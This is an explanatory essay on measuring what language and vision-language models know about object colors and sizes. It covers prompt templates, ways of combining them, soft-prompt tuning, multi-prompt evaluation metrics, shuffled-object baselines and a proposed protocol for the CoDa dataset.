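Generative models are usually given a picture, which can contradict what they have learned. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built Visual CounterFact to study such conflicts. The dataset has 575 pictures of objects in their usual colors and 575 recolored versions. They asked models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" For a picture of a blue strawberry, the right answer is "blue" to the first question and "red" to the second.

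| Model | "This", recolored picture | "Most", usual color | "Most", recolored picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Janus-Pro | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

All three models correctly name the color of the strawberry in the picture, but they often give that same color when asked about strawberries in general. These two questions differ in the same way as the templates "This banana is [MASK]." and "Most bananas are [MASK]." The same happens with size. When an edited picture reversed the usual sizes of two objects, Qwen2-VL's accuracy on the question about the objects' usual sizes fell from 96.6 to 23.2 percent.

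Neither "most" column measures only what a model knows. With the usual colors, a model can get the answer from the picture without having learned anything about strawberries. With the recolored pictures, it may answer "blue" even if it has learned that strawberries are red. Asking the same question without a picture would avoid both problems, although some models may then do worse because they were trained with pictures.

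Golovanevsky and colleagues tested whether the usual color was present before the final answer by applying the model's last step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the vectors from earlier layers. When they showed LLaVA-Next a recolored object and asked about the color of most objects of that kind, the usual color became more probable in the middle and later layers. The color in the picture overtook it only in the final layers.

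## Which ways of choosing and combining templates give a fair measurement?

A researcher who runs a model on several templates has to turn the results into a score. The common ways of doing this answer different questions:

| Rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One template, fixed in advance | How well does the model complete this sentence? |
| Mean of the per-template scores, with their range | How well does the model do with a typical wording, and how much does the wording matter? |
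| Score of the averaged distribution | How good is the answer that the templates give together? |
| One template chosen on separate objects | How well does the model do on new objects, with a wording that suits it? |
| Learned prompt | How well does the model answer once training examples have shaped the prompt? |

Unlike CoDa's rule, none of these uses an object's gold answer to pick the template for that same object. Each can still mislead.

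### One template, fixed in advance

Fixing one template in advance takes the least work and leaves the researcher nothing to select after seeing the results. But the same template can suit one model and not another. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested language models on simple word tasks, such as writing a word without a certain letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in the instruction lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger version of the same model, by 46. Fixing either word in advance would therefore have favored one of the two models.

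A template borrowed from earlier work may not be neutral either. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) point out in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that CLIP's developers tuned their ImageNet prompts on ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images, which raised accuracy by about 5 points. CoDa takes most of its caption-style templates from those prompts. The developers tuned the prompts for naming objects, not colors, so the benefit in CoDa may be small, but they still chose the wordings to suit CLIP.

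### Two kinds of average

Averaging the scores of several templates sounds much like averaging their answers and scoring the result, but the two can disagree. In this invented example, a model chooses among three colors under three templates:

| Object | Template | Yellow | Green | Red | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | Yellow |
| Banana | 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | Yellow |
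| Banana | 3 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.02 | Green |
| Banana | Average | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.07 | Green |
| Tomato | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | Green |
| Tomato | 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Yellow |
| Tomato | 3 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 | Yellow |
| Tomato | Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 | Red |

The three templates score 50, 50 and 0 percent, so their mean is 33 percent. Averaging their distributions gives a score of 50 percent, but with the banana wrong, which two templates had right, and the tomato right, which every template had wrong. For the banana, as in the earlier example, one template gives a wrong color such a high probability that it outweighs the other two. For the tomato, red is a close second in every template, and the templates rank different colors first, so red has the highest average.

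Averaging the colors' ranks instead of their probabilities would reverse both results. Yellow has the best average rank for the banana (1.33, against 1.67 for green), but also for the tomato (1.67, against 2 for red).

Averaging the templates' distributions before scoring can raise or lower accuracy and rank correlations, but it can never make Jensen-Shannon divergence worse. Lower divergence is better, and because the function is convex, the divergence of the averaged distribution is never higher than the mean of the templates' divergences. Averaging also flattens distributions. If a model answered red with one template, green with another and blue with a third, with certainty and for every object, the average would be fairly close to the gold distribution for a shirt, even though the model had shown no knowledge of shirts.

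The mean of the scores is easier to interpret, because a model's high confidence on one template can't outweigh its results on the others. The mean still depends on which templates the researcher includes, so five near-copies of one sentence would count five times. The range grows with the number of templates. If the scores are normally distributed, the expected range is 1.7 standard deviations with three templates and 3.1 with ten. Sensitivity can therefore seem higher in a study with ten templates than in one with three, so it is better to report the standard deviation as well.

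### Choosing a template on separate objects

Researchers can choose a template for each model using one set of objects, then test the model with that template on another set. This gives each model a wording that suits it without the problems of CoDa's rule, because a template that scored best on the first set by luck has no advantage on the second.

How well this works depends on how many labeled objects are available for choosing a template. Perez and colleagues tested it on facts from LAMA, using nine models with 82 million to 175 billion parameters. They had about 12 prompts per relation and only five labeled examples. They held out one example at a time, gave the model the other four, and recorded the probability it assigned to the correct answer. Another criterion, in which the model predicts each example from the ones before it, gave similar results.

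Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. For most model sizes, they beat the average prompt only about 56 percent of the time, and in about 27 percent of cases they lost around 13 points. Using up to 40 examples did not consistently help.

Some of the difference in accuracy between templates is noise. Suppose two templates are about equally accurate overall, but exactly one of them is right for 20 percent of objects. The difference between their measured accuracies then has a standard error of √(0.2/n), where n is the number of objects. This is 20 percentage points with 5 objects, 7 with 40, and 4.4 with the 103 objects in CoDa's validation set.

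But if noise were the only problem, prompts chosen with 40 examples should have been better than those chosen with 5, and they weren't. One possible reason is that Perez and colleagues chose prompts by log probability but judged them by accuracy, and the two measures may favor different prompts. Their labeled examples were also part of the prompt, unlike in a zero-shot color test, so it's hard to say how far their result applies to CoDa. It is still a good reason not to choose a template using only a handful of objects.

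Choosing a template on a separate validation set doesn't remove the template prior, even if the set is large. The validation and test objects have much the same common colors, so a template that biases the model toward white can score highest on the validation set and keep its advantage on the test set.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, give an example from LAMA. The hand-written template for the position a person holds was "[X] has the position of [MASK]". Jiang and colleagues, who used a separate set of facts to choose their prompts, selected "[X] has the position of a [MASK]". The added "a" led BERT to answer "bishop" for 50.9 percent of people instead of 9.5 percent, although "bishop" is correct for only 27.3 percent. Accuracy doubled from 8.0 to 16.1 percent, but it seems unlikely that the change helped BERT recall which people were bishops.

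### Learned prompts

Researchers can also train a prompt instead of choosing one. A language model turns every token into a vector before it does anything else with it. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, replaced the words of a template with vectors that need not match any word, and called the result a soft prompt. For colors, it might have the form

[object] v₁ v₂ v₃ [MASK] v₄,

where the vectors v start out as those of real words or as random numbers. The model's own weights stay fixed. Gradient descent then adjusts the vectors, a little at a time, to make the correct answers to a set of training examples more probable.

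One of their examples is a template for the year of someone's death, "[X] performed until his death in [Y]". It suits a male singer better than a female painter, and tuning can weaken the influence of "performed" and "his" without needing to find replacement words.

With several soft prompts at once, the quantity to minimize is

−Σ log Σ p(t) P(y | t, x),

where the first sum runs over the training pairs of an object x and its correct answer y, and the second runs over the prompts t. Each prompt has a weight p(t), and the weights add up to one, so this is a weighted form of the averaged distribution. The vectors matter far more than the weights. On LAMA, BERT-large scored 39.4 percent with its starting prompts, 40.0 percent after Qin and Eisner adjusted only the weights, and 50.7 percent after they adjusted only the vectors.

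They also let the weights depend on the object, so that a template with a plural verb could get more weight when the noun was plural. They used the language model to estimate how well the object fitted each template. This is a legitimate way to choose a template for each object, since it doesn't use the gold answer. It had little effect, because after training the weights depended very little on the object. This is weak evidence against needing a separate template for each object, at least once tuning has improved the prompts.

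#### What tuning did in ViComTe

Zhang and colleagues tuned soft prompts on 80 percent of ViComTe's objects and tested them on the rest. BERT-base's color correlation (ρ × 100) rose from 26.1 to 48.0. Choosing the best hand-written template for each object gave 47.5, and a classifier trained on BERT's vectors gave 48.0.

This agreement doesn't confirm that a score of about 48 measures BERT's knowledge of color, because all three methods use gold answers. A prompt or a classifier could also raise its score by learning which colors are common overall, and Zhang and colleagues don't report what a single fixed ranking of the colors would score. The color figures for BERT-large are identical before and after tuning, down to the standard deviation, so one row is probably a copying error.

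After tuning, size scores dropped (from 80.0 to 69.9 percent for BERT-base with "larger" templates) and the models' scores became nearly identical. All five models scored between 69.9 and 70.6 percent with "larger", and both sizes of Oscar and the BERT trained to imitate Oscar had exactly the same two scores, 70.6 and 57.3 percent.

The most likely explanation is that the tuned prompts led all the models to rank the nouns in nearly the same order, whatever object was in the first slot. A model could score 100 percent on the size test without using the first object if it always ranked the nouns from smallest to largest. The nouns smaller than a book would be at the top of the list and the larger ones at the bottom, and the same list would be right for an elephant. The training pairs give a rough version of this list, because small things are more often the correct answer to "larger than" than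 big things are.

#### Does tuning teach the answers?

Zhong and colleagues tested directly whether a prompt can learn answers from its training examples. They tuned soft prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which can't have learned any facts. They did the same with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for real words instead of vectors, and also trained the whole model for comparison. The table shows accuracy on a version of LAMA, in percent:

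| Method | Trained BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written template | 30.6 | – |
| AutoPrompt | 44.6 | 0.0 |
| Soft prompt | 50.8 | 19.9 |
| Training the whole model | 51.9 | 19.8 |

A soft prompt produced the correct answer for a fifth of the facts even with a model that contained no factual knowledge. Nearly all of these correct answers were the most common answer for the relation, such as "French" for native languages.

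BERT may know some of the facts that a guess also gets right, so subtracting 19.9 from 50.8 would not give the share of facts it knows. Zhong and colleagues instead sorted the facts into easy and hard ones. A fact is easy if at least one of three models can predict it from the training examples alone, and hard otherwise. Two of the models are BERTs with some or all of their weights randomized. The third is a simple classifier that looks at the words in a name and learns, for instance, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe. About 10,500 facts are easy and 23,500 are hard.

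Compared with the hand-written templates, soft prompts raised accuracy from 41.5 to 75.6 percent on the easy facts and from 24.3 to 33.0 percent on the hard ones. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from the training examples. The gain of about nine points on the hard facts is better evidence that tuning brings out something BERT had learned, though Zhong and colleagues caution that these facts may also be predictable from the examples in other ways.

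A method can score zero with random weights and still have the same problem. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95 percent of the time. One of them, "[X] explorers voting municipal → consecrated [MASK].", produced "bishop" for every person in LAMA. AutoPrompt seems to need a trained model to find such prompts, so testing it with random weights doesn't reveal the problem.

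Qin and Eisner ran a different check, splitting the facts so that no answer appeared in both the training and test sets. On this split, tuning added 4.1 points for BERT-base and 3.2 for BERT-large, compared with 16.6 and 12.2 on the ordinary split. The new split may be too harsh, because a prompt that has learned to favor the training answers will steer the model away from the correct ones. The true benefit could lie between the two results.

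Researchers could do the same for color by tuning a prompt on red, green and brown objects and testing it on yellow and orange ones. They could also easily add a random-weights control to ViComTe. Without either test, a tuned score such as BERT's 48.0 measures the combined effect of the model and the training labels.

### Evaluation with many prompts

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right way to combine prompts depends on the purpose of the evaluation. They had a language model paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks, which gave around 200 usable versions per task, and tested each version on 100 examples. If s(i) is a model's score on the whole task with instruction i, their measures are

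MaxP = the highest s(i),

AvgP = the mean of all s(i),

Sat = 1 − (MaxP − AvgP),

CPS = Sat × MaxP.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the maximum score across templates to developers building one application, such as a program that sorts news articles. These developers will put every input into the same template, so they need to know how well each model does with its best one. The researchers recommend the average to companies that publish a new model, since other people will word their requests in many ways. The combined score, CPS, is meant for products such as chatbots, where a model should do well with its best template and not much worse with other wordings.

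Their maximum, like the rule that Alper and colleagues used, allows each model one instruction for the whole task, but they advise developers to confirm the choice on new examples. The maximum also has a practical purpose, which a test of knowledge lacks. Nobody will use a model that switches templates for each fruit, because choosing the template requires knowing the fruit's color.

A model's maximum accuracy across instructions can be far above its average. In a task about rhyming words, Falcon and Vicuna tied for first place when each model was scored on its best instruction, with an accuracy of 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. Falcon's saturation, which is 1 minus the gap between its maximum and its average, is therefore 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. Its combined score is saturation times maximum, or 0.43 × 0.74 = 0.32. A hypothetical model with a maximum of 0.60 and an average of 0.50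 would have a higher combined score of 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54.

#### Do the templates rank the models in the same order?

To measure this, Mizrahi and colleagues use Kendall's W. Each of m templates ranks n models, and R is the sum of a model's ranks:

W = 12 Σ (R − R̄)² / (m²(n³ − n)),

where R̄ is the average of the sums. W is 1 if all the templates agree on the order and close to 0 if the orders have nothing in common. Suppose two templates rank three models 1, 2, 3 and a third template ranks them 2, 1, 3. The sums are 4, 5 and 9, their average is 6, and W is 12 × 14 / (9 × 24) = 0.78.

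W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on fifteen harder reasoning tasks. In 15 of these 25 tasks, at least one pair of instructions produced mostly opposite rankings of the models.

Strict scoring may account for part of this disagreement, as Hua and colleagues found it did in other tests. Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer to the reasoning tasks as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, a rule they call somewhat strict but fair. Color tests with a fixed set of candidate answers don't have this problem, so their rankings may agree better.

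About one in eight paraphrases didn't mean the same as the original, yet removing them hardly changed the ranking of the models by any of the three measures (the average τ between the rankings before and after was 0.95 or higher). Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that the paraphrases don't need checking by hand, but skipping that check would be risky for object properties. A program that paraphrases "Most bananas are yellow" may well produce "This banana is yellow" or "a yellow banana", and such changes would push the answers in a consistent direction rather than adding random errors.

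#### Saving on the number of runs

Running every template on every question is expensive with a large model and hundreds of templates. Mizrahi and colleagues estimated the average score across templates for OpenAI's models by drawing a random paraphrase for each question, and repeated this 20 times.

Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimate the whole distribution of scores across templates, so that a researcher can also report the median or the worst tenth. Their method, PromptEval, runs only some combinations of template and question and predicts the others with a statistical model. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which comes from educational testing:

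P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)),

where a measures how much a template helps and b how hard the question is. Other versions also use features of the templates, such as vectors that represent their text, so what the method learns about one wording can inform its estimate for a similar one. Training those vectors specially for the purpose brought some further improvement, but it needs so much evaluation data that Polo and colleagues expect ordinary pretrained vectors to be more practical in most cases.

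The Rasch model assumes that a helpful template helps with every question. In a color test, the template prior breaks this assumption, because a template that favors white makes the question about snow easier and the one about coal harder. The estimated average for a template may still be accurate if the researcher samples the objects at random, but the predictions for single objects would not be. For CoDa, there is little need for estimates, because testing all 521 objects with ten cloze templates takes only 5,210 runs of a masked model.

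#### More than one score for each fact

*What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) tests factual knowledge with many prompts per fact and reports accuracy, consistency and reliability separately. It concludes that language models hold more knowledge than the best template reveals.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the generous and strict definitions of knowledge separate names. A model has encoded a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one context, such as when completing the source text from just before the answer. It knows the fact only if it answers correctly however the question is phrased, including when the question is reversed. A fact that is encoded but not known points to a recall problem, which needs a different remedy than a missing fact.

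This distinction would be useful for object properties because it makes clear which of the two a score measures. But the test for encoding relies on right answers being hard to produce by accident. That is reasonable when the answer is the name of a person or town and the surrounding text doesn't give it away. With eleven colors and ten templates, however, random guesses would pass the test for most objects. The strict test is fair only if all the wordings ask for the typical color.

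### A proposal for CoDa

CoDa already has what a fairer measurement needs, because Paik and colleagues divided its objects into 311 for training, 103 for validation and 107 for testing (106 in one place in their paper). They used the division for their trained probes. The following protocol, which is a proposal and not an established method, would use it for templates as well:

1. Before running any model, sort the cloze templates by meaning, and keep only those that ask what is typical of a kind of object. That rules out "This ruler is [MASK]." and "All rulers are [MASK]."
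2. Run each model on the remaining templates with the validation objects, and choose the template with the highest average τ.
3. Score the chosen template on the test objects.
4. Report the mean, standard deviation, lowest and highest score of all the templates on the test objects, and the score of the averaged distribution.
5. Report how far the templates agree, as the average τ between the color rankings that two templates give for the same object. In a comparison of several models, add Kendall's W.
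6. Repeat the whole procedure with shuffled objects, as explained below.

Choosing templates by τ makes better use of the validation objects than choosing by accuracy, because τ uses the whole ranking. In most of CoDa's published results, τ for a single object has a standard deviation of about 0.2, so an average over 103 objects has a standard error of about 0.02.

The test set is rather small for measuring accuracy precisely. At 40 percent correct, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points for all 107 objects and 7.7 for the 41 single-color ones. Zero-shot models don't need the training objects, so researchers who test only such models could divide all 521 objects into five parts, choose the template on four and score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for scoring. By Hugging Face's count, 7 of the 2,140 combinations of test object and template are missing from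 the data, all for any-color objects.

#### Scoring each object with another object's answers

The shuffled-object baseline estimates what a model would score if its answers had nothing to do with the object. The researcher takes the model's answers for each object, under all the templates, and scores them against the gold distribution for a different object. For example, the answers for spinach might be scored against the colors of bananas. The selection rule stays the same. If the rule picks the best template for each object, it now picks the spinach answer closest to the colors of bananas. If it picks one template using the validation objects, the researcher shuffles those objects too and chooses again.

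The average score over, say, 1,000 random shuffles is the baseline. The share of shuffles that score at least as high as the real answers estimates how often chance alone would produce a score that high.

In this invented example, two models each answer three templates, and an object counts as correct if any template gets it right:

| | Model that ignores the object | Model that uses the object |
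|---|---|---|
| Answers for banana | Yellow, green, red | Yellow, yellow, yellow |
| Answers for spinach | Yellow, green, red | Yellow, green, green |
| Answers for tomato | Yellow, green, red | Yellow, red, red |
| Score with own answers | 100% | 100% |
| Score with another object's answers | 100% | 33% |

Both models get a perfect score, but swapping the answers lowers only the second model's score. The second model still gets the banana right because its first template always produces "yellow".

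The baseline keeps the template prior because it uses the model's own answers. A template that produces "white" for half the objects still does so after the shuffle, and it still benefits as much from the number of white objects in the dataset.

This shuffle keeps the correlation between templates because it moves all the answers about one object together. If ten templates gave nearly the same ranking for spinach, and the shuffle gives those rankings to the banana, choosing the best of them helps as little as it did before. The chance calculation for CoDa's rule had to treat the rankings as independent or guess how similar they were. Shuffling each template's answers separately would preserve every template's prior but lose much of this similarity, so the baseline would usually be too high.

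The shuffle removes only the link between the object in the prompt and the object in the gold data. A model with random weights is a less exact control because it also lacks the trained model's preferences among colors.

The baseline isn't the score of a model that knows nothing. Some objects will receive answers from an object of the same color, so a model that has learned the color of lemons will sometimes be right about bananas. A perfect model would therefore score above zero after the shuffle too. To allow for this, researchers can rescale an accuracy S with its baseline S₀ as

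(S − S₀) / (1 − S₀),

which is 0 at the baseline and 1 for a perfect score. With a single template, S₀ is on average the sum, over the colors, of the share of objects for which the model gives that color times the share for which it is correct. The rescaled score is then Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters.

Shuffling doesn't remove the advantage of a model whose training text resembles the templates, so researchers who compare BERT with a model trained on captions should report results for plain statements and caption-like sentences separately. A tuned prompt also needs its own controls, because it can learn from its training labels that objects with "leaf" in their names tend to be green. This link between object and color would raise the score above the shuffled baseline even if the model had never learned the color of a leaf.
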